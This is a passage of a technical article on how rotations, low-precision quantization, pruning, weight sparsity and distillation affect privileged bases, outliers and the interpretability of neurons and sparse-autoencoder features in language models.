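### Would losing neurons make networks harder to understand?

Arora and colleagues traced behaviours in Llama to a few hundred neurons, but an isotropic layer would have no such ready-made units. Bird sees this as an opportunity because, if every set of axes is equally valid, researchers can choose the most useful one and rewrite the network using those axes as its coordinates.

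Bird proposes choosing the axes with independent component analysis. If a researcher folded the resulting rotation into the weights, each coordinate of the running network would be one component, which they could monitor directly. Bird's version needs batch normalization, which has its own axes, so folding in the rotation either requires an extra matrix multiplication or changes the function slightly. The independent-component axes would also generally differ from those that make weight matrices diagonal, so a layer couldn't have both benefits. Bird gives the algebra but no experiment showing that the components are meaningful.

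Researchers can already run the same analysis on recorded activations from any network. An isotropic layer only adds the option of building the result into the weights, which makes monitoring more convenient but doesn't reveal new features.

Choosing good axes also doesn't make the layer compute each coordinate independently. In the $(3,4)$ example, isotropic tanh returned 0.6 for the first coordinate. If the second coordinate rises from 4 to 40, the first output falls to about 0.07, even though its own input hasn't changed. With elementwise tanh it would stay at 0.995. A researcher tracing a circuit through an isotropic layer has to account for the scaling factor that all the coordinates share, though for any single input this factor is a known number and the layer is a linear map multiplied by it.

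It is also unclear whether isotropic layers would learn features as sparse as those in current models. Bird's Spotlight Resonance experiments linked activation clustering to elementwise nonlinearities, so independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders might find less structure in isotropic networks.

Superposition could also become less useful. An isotropic function shrinks large and small coordinates by the same factor, so it can't filter out interference between overlapping features as ReLU does. A network might then store fewer features with less overlap, which would make it easier to understand but probably less capable.

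There is some evidence that isotropic networks use fewer directions than elementwise ones. In Bird's isotropic image classifiers, some singular values stayed large during training while the rest shrank towards zero. Widening the layers from 100 to 1,000 coordinates mostly added to the shrinking group, whereas in elementwise networks the number of large singular values grew with the width. A few strong directions should be easier to study than 1,000 neurons. However, these classifiers reached less than 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they may use few directions because they compute little.

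On current evidence, removing neurons would probably hurt interpretability research more than a free choice of axes would help it. Neurons already help researchers explain a large language model, while nobody has shown that Bird's chosen axes explain even a small image classifier. For a fairer comparison, researchers could train small language models with blocks of 1, 8 and 64 coordinates to the same loss, then count the units needed to explain the same behaviour in each. They could count sparse autoencoder features in all three models, and also neurons in the model with blocks of 1.

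## Low-precision arithmetic and rotated weights

Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits saves memory and makes the model run faster. Developers usually train large models in 16 bits and often cut this to 8 or 4 before deploying them. Outlier dimensions make using fewer bits difficult, so developers have a reason unrelated to interpretability to remove them. A common remedy is to rotate the activations, which reduces rounding errors but doesn't remove the original axes.

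### How one large value spoils the grid

Quantization rounds every number to a point on a grid. With 4 bits, the grid has at most 16 points. A common version uses the multiples of a step size $s$ from $-7s$ to $7s$, and chooses $s$ so that the largest coordinate just fits:

$$s = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{7}, \qquad \hat x_i = s\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{x_i}{s}\right)$$

Suppose a vector is $(1,-2,2,42)$. The step is 6, so every value smaller than 3 in magnitude rounds to zero and the result is $(0,0,0,42)$. Without the outlier, the step would be about 0.29 and no coordinate would be off by more than 0.15.

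The same thing happens in a vector of realistic size. If 1,279 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the remaining one is 36, the step is about 5.1, and 99% of the ordinary coordinates round to zero.

Giving each coordinate its own step would solve this but slow the computation. A layer multiplies coordinates by weights and adds the products. Hardware can do this in fast 4-bit arithmetic if all the terms in a sum share one step, because it can then apply the step once at the end.

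Weights are easier to round than activations because they have fewer outliers. Rounding only the weights saves memory, but the multiplications still run at higher precision. Outlier activations can still do damage, because they magnify the rounding error of every weight they multiply. *Bit-by-Bit* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error in one output of a layer with rounded weights is at most half the weights' step size times the sum of the activations' absolute values.

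Their remedy keeps the axes but copies a troublesome coordinate and gives each copy about half of its weights. This leaves the output unchanged and shrinks the range that the weights' grid has to cover. Combined with training that lowers the precision in stages, it gave a Llama-2 7B model with 2-bit weights and activations a perplexity of 7.72, compared with 5.47 at 16 bits. The method works because the trouble is concentrated in a few coordinates that developers can identify.

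Rotation spreads the trouble out instead. Consider this matrix, which is its own inverse:

$$H = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation turns $(1,-2,2,42)$ into $(21.5,-18.5,-22.5,21.5)$. The largest magnitude falls to 22.5, so the rounding step falls from 6 to 3.2. Rounding this vector and rotating it back gives about $(1.6,-1.6,1.6,43.4)$. The outlier is slightly too large, but the small coordinates keep their signs and rough sizes, and the total squared error falls from 9 to 2.6. The benefit grows with the number of coordinates. In the vector with 1,280 coordinates, a random rotation would reduce the step from 5.1 to about 0.7.

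### QuaRot step by step

The matrix $H$ is a small Hadamard matrix. All entries of a Hadamard matrix have the same magnitude, so it spreads each coordinate evenly across all coordinates. Applying it also takes little compute. For 4,096 coordinates, a fast algorithm takes about 49,000 additions and subtractions, whereas an ordinary matrix of that size would take 16.8 million multiplications.

*QuaRot* applies Hadamard rotations throughout a trained transformer. It folds them into the weights where possible, but when a nonlinear step or position encoding prevents this, the model has to compute the rotation for every token.

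| Values to rotate | Obstacle to folding | Rotations computed at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | None, once the normalization gains are folded in | None |
| MLP neurons | The elementwise nonlinearity | One before the down-projection |
| Attention values | Heads weight the tokens differently | Only the mixing between heads |
| Queries and keys | Rotary position encoding | One within each head |

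The method rotates the residual stream by flipping the signs of random coordinates and then applying a Hadamard matrix. Together, these steps are the rotation $R$ from the symmetry argument, and the weights absorb it completely.

The neurons need a different treatment. The layer computes its hidden vector $h$ as usual, and a Hadamard matrix $H$ then rotates it. The down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ becomes $W_{\text{down}}H^\top$, so the layer's output is

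$$W_{\text{down}}H^\top Hh = W_{\text{down}}h$$

The rotation cancels, but the numbers that the computer rounds are those of $Hh$, which have no large outliers.

Queries and keys can be rotated only after position encoding, which itself rotates pairs of their coordinates. Applying the same rotation to both doesn't change their dot product. The model can therefore store the keys and values of earlier tokens at 4-bit precision, which saves a lot of memory on long texts.

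The method rounds nothing until these changes are made. It then rounds the weights with GPTQ, an algorithm that adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors. It rounds each token's activations with a separate step size. The table shows results for Llama-2 with weights, activations, and stored keys and values all in 4 bits. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks, in percent.

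| Model | Perplexity, 16 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.47 | 6.10 | 69.8 | 65.6 |
| 13B | 4.88 | 5.40 | 72.6 | 69.8 |
| 70B | 3.32 | 3.79 | 77.1 | 76.0 |

With SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales coordinates without rotating them, the 7B model had a perplexity of 83.12. In tests on a single layer of the 70B model, 4-bit arithmetic made prompt processing up to 3.33 times as fast and reduced peak memory during text generation by a factor of 3.89.

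### Large neuron activations and learned rotations

Some of the largest values are in the vector of neuron activations that enters the down-projection. *SmoothRot* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) describes activations above 1,000 in gated models, usually in a few neurons and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops and line breaks. Llama-2 7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, so a rotation spreads a single activation of 1,000 across all the coordinates, at about 10 in each. That can still be much larger than the other neurons' contributions.

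Czakó and colleagues therefore shrink the large neurons before rotating them. In gated layers this adds no computation, because the rescaling can be built into the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. When they rounded the weights to the nearest grid point, shrinking the neurons first lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 7B from 8.33 to 7.51. When they used GPTQ instead, the perplexity was 6.11 with or without the shrinking.

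SpinQuant, which Czakó and colleagues included in their tests, learns a rotation of the residual stream that reduces the damage from rounding, instead of using a random one. It keeps an ordinary Hadamard matrix before the down-projection. It reached a perplexity of 6.32 on Llama-2 7B. The learned axes suit the rounding grid, but there is no reason to expect features to lie along them.

### Recovering the original axes

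Before rounding, the rotated model computes the same function as the original. Anyone who knows $R$ can multiply the recorded stream by $R^\top$ to recover the original coordinates, including the outliers.

Someone with both the original and rotated models can compute the rotation $R$. The rotated embedding matrix is $RW_E$, and the vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so comparing the two embedding matrices determines $R$. Someone with only the rotated model cannot compute $R$, but principal component analysis could still find the direction of a very large outlier. The weak preference of ordinary features for the native axes would be much harder to detect.

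The nonlinearity acts on the original neurons before the Hadamard matrix is applied, so a researcher can still observe the neurons by recording $h$ before the rotation. Isotropic layers, by contrast, have no neuron axes to recover.

Rounding destroys information that no later step can recover. In the example with four coordinates, rotating back gave $(1.6,-1.6,1.6,43.4)$ instead of $(1,-2,2,42)$. Without the rotation, rounding would have erased the three small coordinates altogether. Rotating the weights may therefore make a 4-bit model easier to interpret, provided researchers can undo the rotation.

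### A grid has axes too

Rounding is an elementwise nonlinearity, so it also treats the axes differently from other directions. Rounding to whole numbers leaves $(1,0)$ unchanged. If we first rotate it by 45 degrees, it becomes $(0.71,0.71)$, which rounds to $(1,1)$, and rotating that back gives $(1.41,0)$.

When developers train a model with rounding, its layers take rounded copies of the residual stream as input, so the stream has a privileged basis by design. Replacing Adam with Muon and using a single normalization gain would not remove this basis.

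The effect on features is harder to predict. Placing one large feature on an axis increases the rounding error in every other coordinate, because it widens the rounding step they share. Coordinates of equal size can be rounded much more accurately. A vector whose entries are all 1 or −1 has no rounding error, and it points into a corner between the axes, as far from any single axis as possible. Training with rounding might therefore push activations into the corners, much like those in Bird's autoencoders with 96 privileged directions. The axes would then matter, but single coordinates would be no easier to interpret. Excess kurtosis would be low or negative, so the usual test would not detect the effect.

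Newer 4-bit formats can also make a model's output depend on the order of its coordinates. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, and MXFP4, an industry standard, give every block of 16 or 32 neighbouring values its own scale. An outlier then harms only the values in its block. But swapping two coordinates from different blocks changes which values share a scale, and this can change the result.

### Outliers in 4-bit pretraining

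In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked outliers while training models in NVFP4. They compared a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which uses softmax attention, to a 1.3-billion-parameter model that uses gated linear attention, which has no softmax and needs less compute.

They traced the outliers to several components. Softmax gives a token almost no weight only when its score is far below the highest score, and the largest score in the Qwen model grew from 4 to 10 during training. In the linear-attention model, the gates that control how much the model retains reached values of about 350. SwiGLU also amplifies large values. The two rows of up-projection weights for a neuron became more similar during training. When the two rows point in the same direction, doubling a large input makes the neuron's activation about four times as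 large.

Early in training, from about step 400 to step 5,400, the large values moved from one coordinate to another. They later settled in a few fixed coordinates, which the researchers call hot channels. High values also accumulated in the deepest layers, especially the last four.

This doesn't show that rounding makes networks favour the axes, because Dong and colleagues trained with AdamW, which has a similar effect at higher precision. The largest coordinates in McClendon and colleagues' Pythia model also settled early, without any 4-bit arithmetic. A better test would be to train Park and colleagues' design with Muon, both with and without 4-bit rounding. In that design, little besides rounding error can distinguish the stream's axes, so any difference between native and rotated axes that appeared only in the 4-bit model would come from the 4-bit grid.

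Current training recipes differ in where they apply rotations. Nvidia's recipe and an MXFP4 recipe from Amazon use random Hadamard rotations only in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. In the forward pass, Nvidia's recipe rounds along the ordinary axes. QuEST, a method for training with rounding, rotates both the inputs and the weights of each layer in the forward pass. The two rotations cancel in the multiplication, so the stored stream keeps its axes. But QuEST rounds along the Hadamard axes, so any pressure from rounding would favour those axes instead.

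The rotations modestly reduce the loss. After 60 billion tokens, the linear-attention model trained with Nvidia's recipe had a loss 0.94% above a 16-bit model's. Dong and colleagues reduced this gap to 0.59% by correcting the layer's output for rounding errors in the hot channels. Removing the Hadamard rotations from their improved recipe widened the gap to 0.73%.

Their correction relies on the outliers staying in known coordinates, so the list of hot channels can stay fixed later in training. Keeping outliers on the axes can therefore improve efficiency, as can removing them. However, the full recipe made training 8.6% slower for the linear-attention model and 12.9% slower for Qwen.

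There is less reason to use rotations at 8 bits. In *µnit Scaling*, Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 13 billion parameters using 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in all hidden layers. The models matched higher-precision ones and trained up to 33% faster. The method changes how the network scales and normalizes its values but uses no rotations.

### Fewer outliers can mean larger errors

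If outliers were the main obstacle to rounding, models with fewer of them should lose less accuracy when rounded. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained with six optimizers: AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, Scion and PSGD. The largest models were trained with only the first three.

For each size, they compared models with the same validation loss. They rounded the weights and the inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits, without rotations, and measured average accuracy on three benchmarks. They also measured kurtosis and the ratio of the largest value to the median value in a token's vector.

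Neither measure predicted which 760-million-parameter models would perform well after rounding. Models trained with Muon had the lowest ratio of largest to median value but were among the worst after rounding. Those trained with Shampoo had the highest ratio, yet gave the best results at every size above 125 million parameters. The table shows percentage accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters.

| Optimizer | Best 16-bit model | Rounded to 4 bits after training | Trained with 4-bit rounding |
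|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 68.16 | 63.88 | 67.34 |
| AdamW | 67.93 | 62.51 | 66.82 |
| Muon | 69.19 | 47.75 | 67.08 |

The middle column uses the models with matched loss rather than the best ones, so the drop from the first column is approximate, but it was clearly far larger for Muon than for the other two. The gap between Shampoo and AdamW is small, and was only 0.04 points at 760 million parameters.

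Vlassis and colleagues explain this by following the error through the network. At each step $\ell$, they divide the squared length of the error by the squared length of the correct activation, and split the result into three parts:

$$R_\ell = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell$$

$A_\ell$ is the error inherited from earlier steps, $B_\ell$ is the new error from rounding at this step, and $C_\ell$ measures how the two interact. Outliers mainly affect $B_\ell$, but nearly all of the total was inherited error. The total therefore depends mostly on how much each step amplifies the error it receives. This amplification compounds, so if each of 25 layers increased the squared error by 10%, it would be about 11 times as large at the end.

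Linear layers amplified errors most in the models trained with Muon and least in those trained with AdamW and Shampoo. A layer amplifies the relative error when its weights stretch the error more than they stretch the signal. Muon may contribute to this by strengthening weak directions, which leaves fewer directions in which an error can shrink. But Shampoo also evens out strong and weak directions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

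Shampoo's outliers may come from the model architecture, since the optimizer itself favours no axes. The models used the OLMo2 architecture, whose normalization layers have a separate gain for each coordinate, and Park and colleagues found that such gains are enough to sustain outliers under Muon.

Park and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, because their outlier-free model kept more of its accuracy after 4-bit rounding than their Adam model did, though it still lost almost 9 points. The two studies are compatible if outliers matter most when they are extreme, as they were in that Adam model. The AdamW models of Vlassis and colleagues lost far less accuracy, perhaps because OLMo2 normalizes queries and keys, which can suppress outliers. When outliers are moderate, differences in how errors spread can determine which model loses more accuracy.

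Vlassis and colleagues also trained their Muon models without any of the other changes that Park and colleagues needed to remove the outliers. When Vlassis and colleagues compared outliers with accuracy, they measured outliers only at the output of the last layer, so the comparison leaves out large values among the neurons. Their neurons used a squared ReLU, which makes large activations even larger.

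It is unknown whether using Muon only for fine-tuning affects rounding. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari tried to test this in *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), but later discovered that their software had used AdamW in every run.

Muon's disadvantage mostly disappears when the model trains with rounding. The three models in the last column of the table used QuEST, which applies Hadamard rotations in the forward pass, and they scored within about half a point of one another. The experiment changed the training and the rotations together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But a developer who plans to train in 4 bits has little reason to avoid Muon.

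### Features and neurons after rounding

Researchers usually study a model at high precision, but many users run a copy with rounded weights. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder features survive the rounding. Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits and applied the same autoencoder to the residual stream before and after rounding. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9 on the same tokens.

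| Bits | Pythia: surviving features | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: surviving features | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Most features that failed the test at 6 bits were degraded but not lost. In Gemma, every feature that failed still had a correlation of at least 0.5. The survival rate also depends on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with 0.95.

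Features with high peak activations were the most robust. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the quarter of features with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. Weak features can be lost because they are small relative to the rounding error.

Duan concludes that rounding can damage features without worsening perplexity, since Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits while almost a fifth of its features fell below the cutoff. The improvement is weak evidence, however, because Gemma's perplexity before rounding was 458, or 46 when Duan gave the model more context. Both scores are very poor for a model of this size, so something in the set-up may have interfered with its predictions.

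The 4-bit results probably overstate the damage in carefully quantized models, because Duan rounded each weight to the nearest grid point without rotations or GPTQ. But the activations stayed at high precision, and rounding them too would add more error. Duan also kept the autoencoder fixed, so we can't tell whether a feature disappeared or now points in a slightly different direction. Training a new autoencoder on the rounded model would help separate the two. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared old and new autoencoders and found that the old ones did almost as well, but it tested models with some weights removed rather than rounded.

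Blurred features may do more harm when a task depends on many of them. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small, heavily quantized models still write rare words that they can no longer define. One feature might be enough to produce a word, while a definition depends on many slightly blurred features. This explanation is a guess, because the study didn't examine the models' internals.

There is less evidence about neurons. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared the first, middle and last layers of several 16-bit models, with about 3 to 7 billion parameters, to those of their 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The share of dead neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input, hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, for example, it was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits.

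The number of neurons with a large influence on the answer changed more, but in no consistent direction. At 4 bits, it rose from 1,280 to 1,393 in Llama-2 7B and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. Singh and Sajjad also counted pairs of neurons with nearly the same activations. At 4 bits, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had fewer such pairs, and Llama-2 7B had slightly more.

These counts could stay the same even if every neuron began responding to different inputs. Such a change is unlikely, because rounding changes each neuron's weights only slightly and leaves them in the same place. But the errors build up over layers, and neurons near the end of the network receive all of them. Researchers could apply Duan's test to neurons by correlating each neuron's activations before and after rounding. They could also trace Arora and colleagues' circuits in a 4-bit copy of Llama and check whether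 the same few hundred neurons still account for the model's choice of verb.

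## Pruning, sparse weights and smaller models

Which weights are zero depends on the axes in which a model stores its weights, so methods that favor zeros give those axes a special role. Other methods shrink a model by removing whole directions. They can rotate the weights first, so the original axes no longer matter. Training a narrower model keeps the neurons' privileged basis but might force each neuron to represent more features.

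### Why zeros depend on the axes

Suppose two neurons read from a residual stream with two coordinates through the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each neuron reads one coordinate and ignores the other. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees anticlockwise and let the weights absorb the rotation, $W$ becomes

$$WR^\top = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.12 & 2.12 \\ -0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

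The number of nonzero weights rises from two to four. The sum of the squared weights is 10 in both matrices, so ordinary weight decay penalises both equally, but a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours $W$.

In a large residual stream, too, a neuron needs only one weight to read a feature that lies on an axis, but 2,048 weights to read one spread over 2,048 coordinates. Rewarding zero weights therefore favours features on the stream's axes, even with a rotation-equivariant optimizer such as Muon.

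### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each step of AdamW, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and lowered the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes, or writes back to it.

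They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when all activations outside it were fixed at their averages. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active on both kinds of mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type.

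Individual coordinates of the residual stream also have meanings in these models. In another circuit, one coordinate holds the nesting depth of a list. An attention head computes this depth by averaging over all earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in the complete model.

The kurtosis of the stream's activations rose as the weights became sparser. Adam can produce heavy tails without sparse weights, but it can't easily explain the increase, because all these models used the same optimizer, AdamW. The named coordinates are better evidence than kurtosis because they show that ordinary features, not just a few outliers, lie on the axes.

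Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Hardware is part of the reason. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix units, which work on dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in everything else. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit into dense blocks. The matrix units support a pattern with two zeros in every group of four weights, but this at most doubles their speed. A chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space to route each one separately, so Gao and colleagues expect dense models to remain more efficient on any hardware.

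Making a sparse model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its loss and its circuits, but the researchers couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used a larger model, with 416 million parameters, to predict steps in Lean proofs. But at most 90% of its weights were zero, so at least about 42 million were nonzero.

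Sparse models might also help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. Each bridge starts with a learned linear map, which can absorb a rotation of the dense model's stream, so the bridge doesn't need the dense model to have special axes of its own.

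### How far to trust the circuits

A replication on short stories, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits. Further tests found that the circuits often don't show what the complete model does.

One test used a nonsensical task, predicting "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed their meaning once the rest of the model was removed. One of them separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the complete model.

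These results concern the search for circuits rather than sparse training, and the replication mostly set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average. Still, a small circuit is weaker evidence of a simple mechanism than it appears. A comment on the post suggests that the recent work on neuron circuits could have a similar problem, because removing many nodes at once allows their effects to cancel. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated contributions instead of searching directly for a low loss, which should make such cancellation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

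Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights rather than circuits in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight in an MLP layer to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing where these tokens occur. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text.

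By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model were interpretable. For two models with the same architecture, both trained on short stories, the share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. It was 0.4% in Pythia-70m. Each of these weights connects one stream coordinate to one neuron, so its role is easiest to describe if both have a clear meaning. Most of the weights sampled from the sparse models still failed the test, though a weight with several uses would fail even if each use were simple.

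### Rotating before cutting

Suppose activations in two dimensions have a variance of 9 along the diagonal $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$. Each coordinate then has a variance of 5, so deleting either one removes half of the total. If we first rotate the diagonals onto the axes, deleting the lower-variance coordinate removes only 10%.

SliceGPT removes coordinates from the residual stream. Ashkboos and colleagues run sample texts through the model and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the stream varies most. They rotate the stream so that these directions become its coordinates, ordered from most to least variance, and fold the rotation into the weights, as in QuaRot. They then delete the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The matrices become smaller but stay dense, so the model runs fast on ordinary hardware.

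The best directions differ between layers, so each block gets its own rotation. A small extra matrix on the residual connection converts from one block's axes to the next block's. So coordinate 5 of one block has no special relationship to coordinate 5 of the next, and a researcher can't follow a single coordinate through the model.

After Ashkboos and colleagues removed 25% of the stream's coordinates, OPT 66B kept 99% of its average accuracy on five benchmarks, Llama-2 70B kept 96%, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 87%. Brief fine-tuning raised Llama-2 70B to 99% and Phi-2 to 90%. The damage was greater when measured by perplexity, which rose from 3.32 to 4.60 for Llama-2 70B before fine-tuning. SparseGPT, which keeps the original axes and sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, gave a perplexity of 4.98. The two methods offer similar speedups on large models.

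Ashkboos and colleagues got far worse results without the rotation. When they deleted the columns or rows with the smallest norm, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. They don't explain why, but the deletions may have removed outlier dimensions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that most matrices have unusually small weights for reading these dimensions, so deleting the smallest weights could remove the dimensions with the largest values.

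SliceGPT keeps every neuron but narrows the residual stream, which leaves the layers less room to exchange features. When features overlap, they interfere, and the weights can then appear to connect components that may never interact on real text. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, calls these false connections interference weights. A narrower stream should have more of them.

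Low-rank factorization replaces an $n \times m$ matrix $W$ with a smaller product $AB$, where $B$ maps the input to $r$ numbers and $A$ maps these to the output. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, choosing $r = 1{,}024$ halves the number of weights. The architecture does not privilege any axes for the $r$ inner coordinates. There is no nonlinearity between $B$ and $A$, so any invertible matrix can mix or stretch these coordinates without changing the function. A singular value decomposition can order the inner directions by importance, as in Bird's pruning of isotropic layers, but the model doesn't have to keep those axes. Adam could still make the inner axes matter during training, since Singh found that it depends on the axes in this kind of product. Factorization does not remove the MLP's neuron axes, because the elementwise nonlinearity acts after $A$.

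### Features in pruned models

Ordinary pruning sets weights to zero in a trained model and leaves the axes in place. Some methods use the axes to choose which weights to keep. Wanda, for example, scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the typical size of its input coordinate. A weight of 0.1 on an outlier dimension of size 36 scores 3.6, higher than a weight of 1 on an ordinary coordinate of size 1. A random rotation would make the coordinates about equally large and remove this information.

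*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared Wanda with pruning by magnitude alone. Removing half of the weights from Llama 3.2 1B without retraining raised perplexity from 17.7 to 53.1 with Wanda and to 2,583 with magnitude pruning.

They also trained sparse autoencoders on the models before and after pruning. After Wanda removed half of Llama's weights, 71% of the model's features still had a close match. Rare features survived more often than common ones, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that pruning spares specialized information.

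A simpler explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same weights. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features, but Borobia and colleagues used the same seed before and after pruning. Rarely active features receive few updates, so they may match because they stayed close to the same starting point. Comparing autoencoders with different seeds would test this.

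An autoencoder trained on the original model avoids the problem, but good reconstruction after pruning doesn't show that the model can still use its features. On Gemma 3 1B, such an autoencoder left 1.1% of the variance unexplained before pruning and only 2.4% after Wanda removed half of the weights, even though the model's perplexity rose from 64.2 to 34,020.

Removing whole neurons works best if each skill has its own neurons. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) pruned small networks to keep some skills and remove others. In some training runs, this permanently removed the unwanted skills. In others, the skills shared too many neurons for this to work. The amount of sharing depended strongly on the random seed.

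### Do narrow models pack more into each neuron?

Superposition predicts that if a model must represent the same features with fewer neurons, each neuron will respond to more features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how well the neurons of different models can be described. They trained five-layer models on children's stories and varied the number of neurons per layer. In some models, they also kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the others to zero.

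For each of 100 neurons per model, a language model wrote a description of the neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used that description to predict whether other texts would activate the neuron. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | none | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
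| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Neurons in wider layers were slightly easier to describe, as superposition predicts, but each score has an uncertainty of about 0.05. The limit on active neurons helped much more than width did. It also increased the loss, so the last model's loss was only about as low as that of the model with 1,024 neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues also observed packing more directly. They trained 1,024 ordinary neurons to reproduce the output of one 8,192-neuron layer from the model with the limit. This is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For each student neuron, they measured the average activity of the teacher's neurons while that student neuron was active. About 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. One student neuron, for example, combined a teacher neuron for body parts with one for expressions of time.

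Features that often occur together could inflate the figure of 150, but the weights are also evidence of packing. A student neuron's weights had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the corresponding mixture of teacher weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled mixtures. The experiment used only one student width, so it doesn't show how the figure of 150 would change as a layer gets narrower.

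Packing can also reduce accuracy. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained a network with eight neurons to detect whether all four inputs in any of eight groups were on. It reached 78.7% accuracy. They then split each neuron into two and divided its incoming weights between them, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when inputs from the same group stayed together, and to 88.7% when the split was random. Wider networks with the same number of nonzero weights also classified images better. Kong and colleagues didn't test transformers.

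A narrow model can also avoid packing by dropping features. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, use a formula for how many features fit into each dimension of a model's hidden vector when each is active with probability $p$:

$$\frac{1}{p\,\ln(1/p)}$$

For Pythia-410M, they estimated $p$ at 0.0076, which gives a capacity of about 27 features per dimension. Their sparse autoencoder found 28,665 features in the model's 1,024 dimensions, or 28 per dimension, so by this estimate the model was already at capacity. A student with 128 dimensions would have room for only 3,446 of these features and would lose the other 88%.

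The model appeared full partly because of the autoencoder's size. The autoencoder's dictionary had 32,768 entries, 32 for each dimension, and most of them were in use. A larger dictionary would probably have found more features and made the model look overfull.

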